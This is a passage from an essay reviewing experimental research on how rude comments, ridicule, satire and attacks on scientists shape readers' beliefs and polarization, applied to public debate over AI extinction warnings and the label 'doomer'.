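*Reader comments reduce credibility of online stories* (Brossard and Scheufele, 2013), a newspaper article by two of the researchers, describes the design. Half of the participants saw a polite version of the thread and half saw a rude one. The comments had the same content, length and intensity in both, but the rude version added name-calling and curse words. Commenters insulted people on both sides. One called people idiots if they didn't see the benefits, and another called people stupid if they ignored the danger to fish in water tainted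 with silver.

Brossard and Scheufele report 1,183 participants. *Trolls win* (2013), the university's press release, reports 2,338, which may include people who took other versions of the survey. Both figures are large for this field, and the sample was representative of the US population.

Anderson and colleagues chose nanotechnology because most people did not clearly understand it, although more than 1,300 consumer products already contained it. They expected readers to fall back on mental shortcuts, such as their religious values. They therefore asked participants how familiar they were with nanotechnology, whether they supported it and how religious they were, and compared these answers with how risky participants thought it was after reading the thread.

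Rude comments had no significant effect on how risky readers as a whole considered nanotechnology, but they did push readers' views further apart. According to a course blog at the University of Missouri–St. Louis (UMSL, 2013), supporters of the technology saw less risk after reading the rude thread, while opponents saw more. Highly religious readers were also more likely than less religious ones to see nanotechnology as risky after reading rude comments.

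Every participant saw comments, so the experiment cannot show whether the rude thread pushed readers apart or the polite one brought them together. The balanced story may itself have divided people. *Cultural cognition of the risks and benefits of nanotechnology* describes an experiment that gave people balanced information about nanotechnology, and reports strong evidence that cultural values shape how people react to it. Anderson and colleagues found that the division was wider under rude comments than under polite ones.

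Researchers also cannot randomly assign people to be religious. Religious readers may differ from other readers in age, education and politics, and any of these differences, rather than religion, could explain why they reacted differently to the insults.

The theory could also have explained either polarization or its absence. Anderson and colleagues thought that incivility might make readers with strong prior values more polarized, but also that readers who rely on their values might pay less attention to the comments. They looked at three characteristics (familiarity, support and religiosity) and report polarization for two of them. If rudeness had no effect and the three tests were independent, at least one test would be significant by chance about 14% of the time, and two or more less than 1% of the time. Support and religiosity probably overlap somewhat, which makes two chance results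 more likely than that, but chance is still not the most natural explanation.

### How an average can hide two opposite changes

When the effect of one thing depends on another, statisticians call this an interaction. Here, the effect of rudeness depended on what readers already thought. An invented example shows how this differs from general alarm. Suppose half of all readers support a technology and half oppose it, and everyone rates its risk from 0 to 100:

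| Invented ratings | Polite thread | Rude thread, if readers diverge | Rude thread, if everyone is alarmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supporters | 40 | 34 | 46 |
| Opponents | 60 | 66 | 66 |
| Average | 50 | 50 | 56 |
| Gap between the two sides | 20 | 32 | 20 |

Opponents give the same rating in both rude threads, so only the supporters' ratings differ. If supporters become less worried, their change cancels out the opponents' and the average stays at 50.

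Researchers usually write this as an equation. Let U be 1 for readers of the rude thread and 0 for readers of the polite one, and let S be 1 for supporters and −1 for opponents. Then

risk = 50 + a × U − 10 × S + b × U × S

where a is the average effect of rudeness and b is the interaction. In the divergence column, a is 0 and b is −6. In the alarm column, a is 6 and b is 0.

In real data, an effect that is not statistically significant may still exist. If rudeness moved only the opponents, from 60 to 66, then a would be 3 and b would be −3. An experiment could easily detect one of these effects and miss the other by chance. So failing to find a significant average effect doesn't prove that supporters became less worried.

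Brossard and Scheufele blur this distinction in their newspaper article. They report that rude comments polarized readers, but also write that a single personal attack was enough to make participants think the technology's downside was greater than they had thought before. The second claim belongs in the alarm column, and it cannot be true of supporters who came to see less risk. The headline adds a third claim, that comments reduce the story's credibility, although the results in the article are about the technology's risks.

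### A replication too small to settle the question

A research report published in Zurich in 2020, *Gibt es den "Nasty Effect"?* ("Is there a nasty effect?"), repeated the experiment with 162 people at the University of Zurich and added nuclear power as a second technology. Each participant was randomly assigned one of the two. There was no nasty effect for nanotechnology, and the effect for nuclear power appeared only in interaction with people's prior views.

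The first result looks like a failure to replicate, but the study had little chance of succeeding. Splitting 162 people between two technologies leaves about 81 for each. Margins of error shrink with the square root of the sample size, so compared with an experiment on 1,183 people they would be larger by a factor of

√(1,183 / 81) ≈ 3.8

If the original interaction was three standard errors from zero, that would be fairly strong evidence. With 81 people, an effect of the same size would be only about 0.8 standard errors from zero and would reach statistical significance about one time in eight. A null result would then be 88% likely if the original finding was right and 95% likely if there was no effect, so it should barely change anyone's opinion of the original study.

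The calculation assumes that the Zurich participants' views varied as much as those of the American public. If their views varied less, as they might among people at one university institute, the chance of finding an interaction was even lower.

The positive result for nuclear power deserves similar caution because it comes from an equally small group, and small studies that find a significant effect tend to exaggerate its size. A significant result for one technology and a null result for the other also do not show that the effect differs between them.

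If the difference is real, it casts doubt on Anderson and colleagues' suggestion that familiarity with an issue might weaken the effect of incivility. People have argued about nuclear power for decades, yet the effect appeared there. Perhaps the effect depends on readers having a side to defend. In that case, rude threads about AI would have little effect on readers who have never thought about extinction and more on those who have already taken a side.

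A good replication would need to be much larger than the one in Zurich. First estimates of an effect are often too high, so the new study should be able to detect an interaction half as large as the original. Under the same assumption of three standard errors, the study would need about 4,100 people to have an 80% chance of doing so. It should also include a group that sees no comments, and the researchers should publish their analysis plan in advance.

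Donati and Song's survey experiment on racial justice is close in size and did have a published plan, but it varied which side commenters took rather than how rude they were.

### When only one side is rude

In the nanosilver thread, both sides insulted each other. In real threads, believers may be polite and doubters rude, or the reverse. Lu and Tu's experiment on face masks fits such threads better because they varied the tone of the comments separately from the position the comments took.

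In Lu and Tu's study, uncivil comments reduced people's intention to wear a mask (a coefficient of −0.44, with a 95% interval from −0.81 to −0.07). Anderson and colleagues found no average effect of rudeness, and Lu and Tu's coefficient may not show one either. Their statistical model includes interactions between tone, position and prior attitudes, so the coefficient for tone may describe only one combination of position and prior attitudes. The result is better evidence that rudeness mattered than that it lowered everyone's willingness by the same amount.

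In Lu and Tu's study, rudeness seems to have made commenters worse advocates for their own side. The researchers conclude that comments in favor of masks helped the post's message, but that incivility reduced this benefit. Opponents of masks became more willing to wear one when they could not find civil comments supporting their opinion.

A likely reason is that people do not trust rude commenters. In an experiment with 170 people by Graf, Erba and Harn, participants who saw uncivil comments on a news story viewed the commenter less favorably and trusted the information in the comment less. Whether the commenter was anonymous made no difference.

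This suggests that a polite comment arguing against AI risk could lower belief in it more than a string of insults aimed at people who worry about it. Lu and Tu use the term "nasty effect" for readers' belief that a message must be bad if the comments below it are uncivil, which is a judgment about the article and its source. Anderson and colleagues used the term for a growing gap in how people judge a technology, so evidence for one effect is not evidence for the other.

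### Divided opinions and the impression of division

Incivility can also make the public seem more polarized. In an experiment by Hwang, Kim and Huh, published in 2014, people who saw an uncivil online debate thought the public was more polarized than people who saw a civil one did.

Later researchers have sometimes merged the two findings. Yamamoto, for example, cites both experiments to support the claim that online incivility "fosters political polarization". One experiment is about how far apart people's judgments of a risk are, and the other is about how far apart people think they are.

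*Does Media Coverage of Partisan Polarization Affect Political Attitudes* (2017) found that news coverage of a polarized electorate led people to moderate their own positions, even as it made them believe the public was more divided and dislike the opposing party more. The paper suggests that the extreme partisans in the news act as "anti-cues", people whom readers don't want to resemble and so move away from.

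That study used news stories rather than comments, but the same thing could happen in a thread about AI. Someone who thinks extinction is fairly likely might read an angry comment claiming that everyone will be dead by Christmas, and lower their own estimate to avoid sounding like the commenter. They might still feel more contempt for people who dismiss the danger. Asker and Dinas's experiment suggests the opposite effect, since people who read emotional comments became more extreme in their opinions. Which reaction is stronger may depend on whether the rudest comments come from the reader's own side.

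The dislike measured in the study of news coverage is another outcome, affective polarization, which is how much more warmly people feel about their own side than about the other. The evidence that hostile text affects this outcome is stronger. Heterodox Academy, a group that promotes diversity of viewpoints in universities, describes two experiments by Suhay, Bello-Pardo and Maurer in which attacks in reader comments polarized readers. Participants read articles about a debate between Democrats and Republicans, followed by comments attacking Democrats, comments attacking Republicans or, in a control group, neither.

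A preregistered experiment on real social media feeds supports this. In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024), researchers changed how many hostile partisan posts people saw over ten days. One group saw 91% fewer than its control group, and another saw 23% more. The changes altered how participants felt about the other party, and 1,256 people completed the study. Comments that readers have to scroll down to may have less effect than posts that appear in their feeds. The study also measured feelings toward a party, which people have held for much longer than any feelings about AI doubters or believers.

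Rude disagreement may also affect how well people listen. In a later experiment, Hwang and colleagues had people discuss an issue with simulated partners who disagreed either civilly or uncivilly. Incivility made participants feel more negatively about the other side, and those with stronger negative feelings tended to be more closed-minded and argue back more. But participants in uncivil discussions also tended to remember more of the other side's reasons. Anger might make people pay attention, even if they are looking for something to attack. The participants took part in the discussion, so the result may not apply to people who only read comments.

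Comment threads probably make the public look more divided than it is. According to *Distorting Prism of Social Media* (2021), frequent commenters hold more polarized opinions than other Americans, and their comments are more toxic. Someone who takes a thread as a sample of the public would therefore overestimate both how extreme people are and how much they dislike each other. On AI risk, readers could conclude that everyone is either certain of doom or certain that the risk is nonsense, when many people may be unsure.

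### Whether incivility is in the words or in the reader

All of these experiments assume that researchers can write comments that participants will see as rude or polite, as intended. Writing such comments is not simple, partly because researchers disagree about what incivility is. Anderson and colleagues define it as "offensive discussion that impedes the democratic ideal of deliberation", which makes harm part of the definition, but in practice they used epithets and curse words, whether or not these impeded deliberation. Lu and Tu also go by recognizable features such as profanity, name-calling and shouting.

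In *Incivility Does Not Exist* (2026), Vargiu, Nai and Garzia define incivility as breaking the norms of politeness in a way that people judge to be socially inappropriate. Those norms vary between cultures, situations and individuals, so the same sentence can be uncivil to one person and acceptable to another. They conclude that incivility exists only as a perception, not as a property of words.

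The researchers tested how much perceptions of rudeness vary in a February 2024 study of 1,884 Americans. Participants read tweets by pairs of invented election candidates. Each tweet ended with an attack on opponents that used either an insult or ridicule. The researchers randomly varied who made the attack and under what circumstances, and participants rated how impolite and inappropriate it was. The ratings averaged 56 out of 100, with a standard deviation of 23.

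None of their preregistered hypotheses held up. A candidate's gender made no difference, nor did being a political outsider, answering an earlier attack or talking about a moral issue. Two other factors mattered, but in the opposite direction to the one they had predicted:

- Attacks by candidates who stressed strength over kindness seemed 4.2 points more uncivil than attacks by candidates who stressed empathy. The researchers had expected people to be more forgiving of rudeness from someone who seemed aggressive anyway.
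- Attacks in a campaign already full of insults seemed 3.6 points more uncivil than attacks in a respectful one. The researchers had expected people to grow numb.

Vargiu and colleagues suggest that mentioning aggression or insults may have made participants look for them. Whatever the reason, the second result is a reason not to assume that readers of a hostile thread stop noticing the hostility. People who have read such threads every day for years may still have become numb to it, which a single survey cannot test.

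Ratings of incivility also depended on the attacker's party, a result that was outside the preregistered hypotheses but is more relevant to comment threads. Compared with attacks by a candidate whose party was unknown, participants rated attacks from their own party 2.7 points less uncivil and attacks from the other party 3.9 points more uncivil. The 6.6-point difference is about 0.3 standard deviations. Ratings also fell by 1.9 points for each step up a seven-point scale of authoritarian attitudes, or about 11 points across the whole scale, though this is a correlation.

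These results support a weaker claim than the paper's title. Perceptions do depend on the reader, but most of the circumstances that Vargiu and colleagues varied had no effect, and the others moved ratings by only a few points. Every attack in the experiment was an insult or ridicule, so the experiment cannot show how much wording matters. Wording could have a large effect even if readers rate the same attack differently. For example, if polite criticism of the same opponents had scored 10 where the attacks scored 56, wording would matter far more than anything the researchers varied.

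Anderson and colleagues' main comparison is still valid despite this argument. They randomly assigned the wording, so a difference between the polite and rude groups is an effect of the wording, whatever anyone calls it. The explanation for the difference is less certain, because the rude thread was probably not equally rude to everyone. A supporter of nanotechnology may have found "you're an idiot" milder when the commenter aimed it at opponents.

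Combined with Graf and colleagues' finding that people distrust rude commenters, this suggests that a thread could divide readers without making them angry. Readers on each side would notice the other side's insults more than their own side's, discount the arguments that come with them, and be left with the arguments they already agreed with. A balanced thread would then affect each side as if it were one-sided in that side's favor, though none of these experiments tested the whole sequence.

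Asking readers how rude a thread was is a poor substitute for randomly assigning them rude or civil comments. People who disliked the commenters' opinion would rate the thread as ruder, so comparing these ratings with beliefs about AI risk would make rudeness seem to have changed those beliefs even if it had no effect. A better approach is to randomize both the wording and the side that uses it, then compare readers by the version they received. A separate group of people, some worried about AI risk and some doubtful, can rate how rude each comment seems.

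For AI, such a check would have to include the field's own vocabulary. Some people who worry about extinction call themselves "doomers", while others hear the word as an insult. If a researcher used it in the polite version of a thread, some participants might read that version as rude.

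## What ridicule does to those who watch it

Tom's Hardware's joke about the Jets made Hubinger's warning sound silly without disputing the estimate or insulting anyone. A hypothetical reply to the same story, "Better unplug your toaster tonight", would do the same. Unlike a reply that argues with the estimate, the toaster joke gives readers something to laugh at but no reason they can check.

Ridicule makes it socially risky to agree with the person being mocked. Anyone who answers a joke about AI risk with "Actually, I'm worried too" may become the next target. The joke doesn't change the evidence for the risk, but it makes belief in that risk harder to admit. As in the spiral of silence, people could go quiet without changing their minds.

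Ridicule may also work better than insults. Janes and Olson, in *Is It You or Is It Me?*, describe an experiment by Bryant, Brown and Parks (1981) in which university students received one of three course handouts. One used cartoons to ridicule students who skipped the reading, another insulted them without humor, and the third gently reminded them to do the reading. The students who got the cartoons did best on a surprise quiz. Janes and Olson suggest that people who object to a joke look like poor sports, while the joker seems witty instead of rude. A funny commenter might therefore avoid the distrust that Graf and colleagues found toward rude ones. But the quiz measured whether students had done the reading, not whether they had changed their minds.

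### Watching someone mock another person

In 2000, Janes and Olson published two experiments on "jeer pressure", their term for the effect of seeing someone else ridiculed. In the first, participants watched one of three eight-minute videos in which a stand-up comedian mocked another man, told the same jokes about himself, or told jokes with no target.

Participants then rated how funny four cartoons were, on a sheet that already showed fake ratings from "previous participants", with the lowest scores given to the funniest cartoons. People who had watched the comedian mock another man gave ratings closer to the fake ones than the other two groups did. They also seemed more afraid of failing. In a ring-toss game, they more often stood very close to the peg, where it is hard to miss, or so far away that missing would not be embarrassing.

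The second experiment used a lesson on changing a bicycle tire. Either the instructor joked about his own mistakes or an assistant made the same jokes about him. Again, people who saw one person mock another conformed more and seemed more afraid of failing. They were also quicker to recognize words such as "humiliated" and "mocked" on a computer test, which suggests rejection was on their minds. Their quicker recognition of these words statistically explained their fear of failure but not their conformity. Janes and Olson think people may have conformed to avoid standing out.

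The viewers had nothing to fear from a recorded comedian, just as people who read a thread without posting have nothing to fear from the commenters. That makes the result relevant to comments, but there are three problems with applying it to beliefs about AI:

- Nobody in the videos mocked an opinion, and participants were judging cartoons and a bicycle lesson.
- Participants in the first experiment wrote their ratings next to other people's. They may have kept their own opinion and merely avoided writing down an unusual number.
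- Janes and Olson's description of the experiments gives no sample sizes or effect sizes, so it is impossible to say whether the effects were larger than those of ordinary opposing comments.

Participants also moved toward the apparent majority rather than toward the person making the joke. When eight out of ten commenters mock a warning, the jokes and the majority push readers in the same direction. If one commenter jokes and nine are worried, the same tendency might make readers more likely to side with the worried ones.

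Jokes may have little effect on what listeners think of the people being mocked. Janes and Olson describe experiments from 1999 in which disparaging jokes about men or lawyers did not change participants' attitudes toward either group. But in a 1997 experiment, people who recited disparaging jokes about Newfoundlanders, whom other Canadians sometimes stereotype, expressed more negative stereotypes than people who recited harmless jokes. So a joke about AI warnings could affect the commenter who writes it more than the people who read it. Lawyers have high status, though, and jokes may do more damage to a group that people already look down on.

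### Satire about people who deny a risk

Most experiments on mockery and science use material that makes fun of people who deny a danger. In *Climate as Comedy* (2015), Brewer and McKnight randomly assigned 424 students to watch a one-minute clip from *The Daily Show*, *The Colbert Report* or a program about Bigfoot. Both comedy clips mocked climate skeptics by telling the story of a skeptical physicist whose research, partly funded by oil billionaires, confirmed that the planet is warming.

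In their second experiment, reported in *A Statistically Representative Climate Change Debate* (2017), Brewer and McKnight showed 288 participants, with a median age of 21, a segment of *Last Week Tonight* in which the comedian John Oliver talks about either climate change or internet regulation. In the climate segment, Oliver stages a debate in which 97 scientists drown out three skeptics.

| Clip | What participants rated | Control group | Saw the climate clip | d |
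|---|---|---|---|---|
| *The Daily Show* | Own certainty about warming (1–9) | 6.32 | 6.91 | .30 |
| *The Colbert Report* | Own certainty about warming (1–9) | 6.32 | 6.83 | .26 |
| *Last Week Tonight* | Own belief in human-caused warming (1–7) | 5.64 | 5.97 | .24 |
| *Last Week Tonight* | What most scientists believe (1–7) | 5.63 | 6.21 | .44 |

It is doubtful that Oliver's segment changed viewers' own beliefs about global warming. Brewer and McKnight excluded 15 people who had watched it but answered incorrectly when asked what Oliver thinks about global warming. Those 15 believed in warming less than the other viewers, so excluding them raised the viewers' average. The researchers could not exclude similar people from the control group, which never saw the segment. With the 15 included, the effect on people's own beliefs was no longer statistically significant, but the effect on what they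 thought scientists believe still was. As in Lewandowsky and colleagues' climate experiment, the clearer change was in what people thought others believe.

Neither experiment shows that the mockery itself changed anyone's mind, because the clips also contained information. A viewer who learns that 97% of scientific papers taking a position on the cause of global warming attribute it to humans has a reason to believe that humans are responsible, even without the jokes. A fair test would need another group that gets the same facts from a serious presenter.

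Brewer and McKnight found no sign that mockery caused a backlash. The effects did not differ significantly by political ideology in the first experiment or by party in the second. But the first experiment had only about 100 conservatives across three groups, so it could easily have missed a moderate difference.

Stephen Colbert pretended to be a conservative host who denies climate change, and some viewers misunderstood the joke. Among liberals, 65% realized that Colbert believes in warming, compared with 41% of conservatives. Another 22% of conservatives thought he really denied it. Written comments lack a voice or facial expression, so some readers may take a sarcastic comment like "Yes, the robots will definitely kill us by Friday" as a sincere warning.

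In a satirical video from *The Onion*, a fake climate scientist complains about how hard it is to run a worldwide conspiracy about global warming. According to Undark's *Using Satire to Communicate Science*, a 2018 experiment by Anderson and Becker found that this video made students more certain that climate change is happening and more likely to see it as a serious problem. The effect appeared only among those who had not considered the issue important. A Weather Channel video that joked about both sides had no effect.

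Becker and Anderson (2019), in *Using humor to engage the public on climate change*, showed the same two videos to 141 students to study how people process such jokes. They did not report any effects on belief. Students who watched the *Onion* video said they thought harder about it than those who watched the Weather Channel video, by about 0.7 standard deviations. They also said they argued more with the speaker, by about 0.5 standard deviations. The second result is hard to interpret because the *Onion* speaker pretends to believe that warming is a hoax, so students who argued with him may have agreed with the point of the joke.

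Results for vaccines are mixed:

- *Jenny's First Sleepover* is a darkly humorous book about what can happen to unvaccinated children. *Tailoring educational interventions targeting parental vaccine hesitancy*, a review, describes an experiment by McKeever and colleagues that compared it with an official booklet. The satirical approach improved the attitudes of parents with children aged four or younger.
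- The Communication Initiative summarizes research in which a satirical message about the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine caused less reactance among people who held false beliefs about it. The same summary warns that satire can also spread misperceptions and harm people's views of scientists.
- Fischer, Carow and Gillitzer (2021), in *Humor and Fear*, found that a humorous fairy tale about vaccination worked no better than a neutral text. Readers were much more likely to consider the neutral text highly credible.

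The fairy tale suggests that joking has a downside for the person joking. A commenter who mocks an AI warning may not mind, since nobody expects an anonymous joker to be an authority on AI.

### Mockery of people who sound an alarm

Satire about climate skeptics supports a warning, while the toaster joke opposes one. No published experiment appears to have tested how ridicule of AI warnings affects the people who see it. Lauren Feldman, who studies the media at Rutgers University, told Undark that comedy could just as easily undermine science, and that joking about a subject might make it seem less serious. Feldman also thinks people working out a joke have less attention left for arguing with its message. If so, people might accept a joke's message even though the joke contains no argument.

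Research on conspiracy theories is the closest to the AI case, because many such theories also claim that most people are ignoring a danger. *Changing Conspiracy Beliefs through Rationality and Ridiculing* (Orosz, Krekó and colleagues, 2016) tested three ways of reducing belief in conspiracy theories on 813 Hungarians. Rational counterarguments and ridicule of the believers both reduced belief, but encouraging empathy with the people the theories blame had no effect.

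This is the best evidence that mockery can weaken belief in an alarming claim. But the researchers describe their material as "ridiculing arguments", so it may have contained reasons as well as jokes. Conspiracy theorists also rarely have much authority. Ridicule may be less effective against a warning from someone whose job is to study AI systems.

*Testing Logic-based and Humor-based Corrections for Science, Health, and Political Misinformation* (Vraga, Kim and Cook, 2019) compared jokes with explanations of faulty logic as ways to correct misinformation on social media. Both methods reduced false beliefs about the HPV vaccine, but not about climate change or gun control. In this study and the Hungarian one, humor and serious argument worked in the same cases. This pattern fits the idea that a joke's point matters more than the laughter, but two studies are too few to establish it.

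People who are mocked may react differently from those who watch. A study of former conspiracy theorists, *‘I think youtube’s turning me into a flat earther’*, concludes that mockery is ineffective against such beliefs and may make believers defensive. Its participants were looking back on why they had given up their own beliefs, so their accounts are weak evidence of how mockery affects onlookers. A commenter who mocks a worried person could therefore fail to persuade that person and still influence other readers.

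Researchers studying climate satire have mostly tested professional comedians who mock skeptics, but skeptics may write much of the sarcasm that people see in ordinary social media posts. *Social Media, Science, and Attack Discourse* (Anderson and Huntington, 2017) analyzed 4,094 tweets about climate change from a period of extreme weather. Sarcasm and incivility were uncommon overall, but they appeared alongside skeptical views and among users whose profiles mentioned right-leaning politics. Even if sarcastic tweets are uncommon, people may see them often, since one popular joke can reach more readers than hundreds of serious tweets.

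### The word "doomer"

"Doomer" is one of several internet labels modeled on "boomer", and may not have been hostile at first. It became a common name for people who expect AI to cause a catastrophe. Trifunović, Mandić and Baković (2026), in *From Apocalyptic Threat to Object of Mockery*, link the label to disagreement among experts over public warnings, such as a 2023 statement calling for reducing the risk of extinction from AI. Critics used it for people they thought were focusing on distant and purely speculative threats.

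Today, people who reject the warnings often use the word as an insult on X. Some people who work on AI safety use it among themselves as neutral shorthand, and a few apply it to themselves, usually in reply to someone who used it against them.

One objection to the word "doomer" is that it is vague. Some people use it only for those who put the chance of catastrophe above 80%, while others use it for anyone who thinks the risk deserves attention. Hubinger, whose figure is more than 10%, would be a doomer under the second definition but probably not the first.

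Another objection to the word "doomer" is that it turns an estimate into an identity. If someone known as a doomer lowers their estimate from 60% to 20% after reading a good argument, they have changed their mind, but it can look like they are leaving a group. People who dislike the word also point out that others chose it for them, and that it makes a forecast easy to dismiss without discussion.

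People who use the label without hostility reply that they need a short name for a recognizable set of beliefs, and that the alternatives are worse. "AI pessimist" would include Timnit Gebru and Emily Bender, researchers who criticize AI harshly but reject the extinction warnings. "AI safety" covers many people who work on other problems. The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that AI could cause human extinction, promoted "AI notkilleveryoneism", but it never caught on. Some critics of the warnings also complain that the other side started the name-calling with "AI risk deniers".

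People need a short name for this group, but "doomer" may still harm readers. The comment "Another doomer" under Hubinger's warning works much like the toaster joke. It contains no claim about AI, but worried readers can see from it which group they will seem to belong to if they agree. Researchers could easily test whether this affects anyone's beliefs by showing people the same warning from an "AI researcher", an "AI pessimist" or an "AI doomer" and comparing their estimates of the risk.

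### Can jokes about AI make people more careful?

Laughing at AI is different from laughing at people who warn about it. Trifunović and colleagues, ethnographers in Serbia, argue that the risks expressed in ridicule of AI are more plausible than an apocalypse. They collected about 50 jokes, excluding duplicates, from social media and popular lists of AI failures in 2024 and 2025. In one, a chatbot recommends gasoline as a spicy addition to spaghetti sauce. Others mock people who trusted AI too much, such as a lawyer who cited court cases that ChatGPT had invented.

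They are probably right that such jokes can teach caution. A lawyer who has laughed at the invented cases has a good reason to check the next list of citations, and the joke spreads more easily than a training manual. The experiment with the course handouts partly supports this, because students did more of their reading when cartoons mocked those who skipped it. In both cases, the joke targets people who ignored a problem, as climate satire does.

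The claim that these risks are more plausible than a catastrophe has much weaker support. Trifunović and colleagues searched for phrases such as "AI fails" and "AI mistakes", so they were bound to find jokes about mistakes. The examples show that chatbots gave bad advice, but not how dangerous more capable systems would be. A chatbot that recommends gasoline in pasta sauce is dangerous because it is unreliable, whereas the warnings about extinction concern systems that are very good at getting things done.

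The paper also argues that ridicule does not reduce people's perception of risk, but it did not measure how audiences responded. Its own theory suggests the effect might depend on which risk is involved. Following the philosopher Noël Carroll, it holds that a monster becomes funny once it stops seeming threatening, and that AI's absurd mistakes make it comical to imagine the same technology endangering humanity. If that is right, the gasoline joke could make people more careful with chatbots but less worried about extinction.

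Trifunović and colleagues might welcome that outcome, since they think warnings of an apocalypse distract from existing harms. But they also cite a 2025 study by Hoes and Gilardi, which found that such warnings do not reduce people's concern about immediate harms. To measure the jokes' effect, researchers would have to show them to one group and not another, then ask both groups about everyday errors and human extinction in separate questions. A single question about whether AI is "risky" could show no change even if the jokes had made people more worried about errors and less worried about extinction.

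## Comments that attack the messenger, and whether replies repair the damage

Some replies ignore the warning and attack the person who gave it. Ben, the imaginary reader who learned from a comment that Anthropic profits from making AI sound powerful, trusted Hubinger less but kept his own estimate of the risk. People reacted in much the same way in the largest experiment on attacks against scientists.

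### Insults aimed at scientists

In *The effects of witnessing harassment of scientists on public perceptions of science*, Egelhofer, Seeger and Binder (2024) showed 1,246 Germans two social media posts by invented scientists, each linking to an interview about the scientist's research. Half the participants saw only the posts. The other half also saw two abusive comments under each post, which attacked the scientist's competence ("Which fake university did you graduate from?") or looks. The researchers registered their hypotheses in advance, and the sample matched German internet users in age, gender and education.

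| What participants rated (1–5) | No comments | Abusive comments | Loss, as d (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the attacked scientists | 3.65 | 3.39 | 0.32 (0.21 to 0.44) |
| Trust in scientists in general | 3.69 | 3.71 | −0.03 (−0.14 to 0.08) |
| Agreement with a claim by one of them | 3.27 | 3.35 | −0.06 (−0.18 to 0.05) |

The abuse lowered trust in the attacked scientists by about a third of a standard deviation. It did not measurably lower trust in scientists as a group or belief in the claim that rising CO2 levels threaten human nutrition. Unlike many null results in this field, these two are informative, because their intervals rule out drops of more than 0.08 standard deviations in trust in scientists as a group and 0.05 in belief in the claim.

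But participants first read the claim in the questionnaire, after they had read the thread, and some may not have connected it with the insults. A reply to a warning about AI appears on the same page as the warning, so readers could more easily use the reply to judge the warning.

Egelhofer and colleagues argue that abuse does reduce belief indirectly, by lowering trust in the scientist. People who trusted the scientist less also agreed less with the claim, and in their statistical model this indirect loss is 0.09 points. The argument has the same weakness as Lewandowsky and colleagues' argument about perceived consensus, because the researchers randomized the comments but not people's trust. Agreement also didn't fall overall, so the model needs a direct effect of 0.14 points in the opposite direction. A simpler explanation is that the insults lowered readers' opinion of the scientist, but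 readers still judged the claim by what they already thought about CO2.

Abuse lowered trust in the attacked scientists more among people who scored higher on science-related populism, the view that an academic elite ignores the common sense of ordinary people and conspires with politicians. Trust fell by 0.17 points among people one standard deviation below the average, 0.27 at the average and 0.38 one standard deviation above it. It fell at all three levels, whereas in the nanosilver experiment supporters and opponents moved further apart. But abuse still widens the gap in trust if the people who start out most suspicious lose the most. Populism made no difference to the results for scientists in general or for the claim.

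Men's trust in the attacked scientists also fell more than women's (0.40 points compared with 0.16). The size of the loss did not depend on whether the scientist had a male or female name, though many participants did not notice the scientist's gender.

All of these results describe attentive readers, so they may not apply to the many people who skim. Egelhofer and colleagues excluded 1,645 people for failing an attention check, more than they kept. One check asked what the posts were about, so some of the exclusions happened after people had seen the comments. This could bias the comparison if abuse makes people read more or less carefully, but the remaining groups were similar in size, which suggests that any such bias is small.

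### Which accusations readers accept

An insult about someone's looks contains no information about their research. An accusation of bias might. Gierth and Bromme (2020), in *Attacking science on social media*, compared four criticisms that a commenter could make of a study:

- The researchers are incompetent.
- They have a conflict of interest.
- Their methods are unsuitable.
- The topic is too complex for such a simple claim.

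They put these comments under Facebook posts about homeopathy, genetically modified food, crime by refugees and childhood vaccination, all from an invented science page. Each participant saw all four topics and all four criticisms, in varying combinations. The first study had 144 participants and the second had 160, mostly students.

Readers agreed most with the comment about complexity and least with the one about incompetence. In both studies, readers rated the researchers' integrity lowest after reading the accusation of bias. However, those ratings differed significantly from the ratings for only one other comment, the one about incompetence in the first study and the one about methods in the second.

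Ratings of the researchers' expertise hardly depended on which of the four critical comments people saw. The comment calling the researchers incompetent did not make them seem less competent than the other three did. Nobody rated the posts without a critical comment, so all four comments could have lowered the researchers' reputation for expertise by the same amount.

Readers' prior attitudes to the topic mattered far more than the type of comment. The table shows how much each factor improved Gierth and Bromme's predictions of the ratings, as measured by a chi-square statistic. Higher numbers mean a bigger improvement.

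| What readers rated | Prior attitude (study 1 / study 2) | Type of comment (study 1 / study 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the claim | 287.5 / 282.0 | 1.9 / 2.0 |
| Credibility of the claim | 164.8 / 163.2 | 4.6 / 9.4 |
| Researchers' expertise | 94.5 / 78.1 | 5.7 / 1.0 |
| Researchers' integrity | 140.4 / 92.0 | 11.4 / 7.8 |
| Researchers' goodwill | 140.7 / 108.1 | 8.4 / 12.8 |

A person's opinion of vaccines predicted how honest they would find a vaccine researcher better than the choice of accusation did. All four comments were critical, so the table understates the difference that a friendly comment or no comment might have made. Gierth and Bromme chose topics on which many people already have firm opinions, so an accusation might affect readers more when the topic is AI extinction.

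#### When the accuser is an expert

In the second study, Gierth and Bromme presented the commenters as scientists. This time, the comment about complexity reduced how credible readers found the claim significantly more than the comment about incompetence did. As with the infectious disease doctor in Kareklas and colleagues' experiment, a commenter's credentials seem to make readers consider an argument they would otherwise ignore.

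This is a little worrying, because "it's too complex" is a weak argument that can be made about almost any topic, and it is especially weak against a warning. If a computer scientist replies to Hubinger that nobody can predict what future AI systems will do, that is a reason to distrust any precise figure, including a very low one. A reader who lowers their estimate from 5% to 1% because of that reply has misunderstood what uncertainty implies.

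#### Opinions and established facts

The accusations in these studies were vague opinions from strangers, and the type of accusation made no difference to whether readers agreed with the scientific claims. Gierth and Bromme contrast this with an experiment by Barnes and colleagues (2018), which presented criticisms of a scientist as facts. Learning that the scientist had a conflict of interest or had committed misconduct lowered agreement with the scientist's claim about as much as learning that the study had no control group. Learning that the scientist had a poor education or a reputation for sloppiness had no effect.

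An accusation of bias may change beliefs if readers accept it as true. Participants agreed with the accusation more when the topic was vaccines or homeopathy than when it was genetically modified food or refugee crime. Gierth and Bromme suggest that this is because people know how much money the pharmaceutical industry has at stake.

Comments that dispute a claim without accusing anyone may not damage the scientist's reputation. In *When The Public Disagrees*, Nowak and Krämer (2025) showed 301 Germans posts about the long-term effects of COVID-19 from invented experts. Each post had a comment below it that was neutral, rejected the claim calmly or rejected it angrily. Neither kind of rejection had an overall effect on how credible participants found the posts or how much they trusted the experts.

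When the comments were angry, experts who cited research in their posts got higher integrity ratings than experts who told stories about a patient or relative (5.80 against 5.43 out of 7). This was one of several comparisons and barely passed the usual threshold for statistical significance, but citing research is sensible for a scientist in any case.

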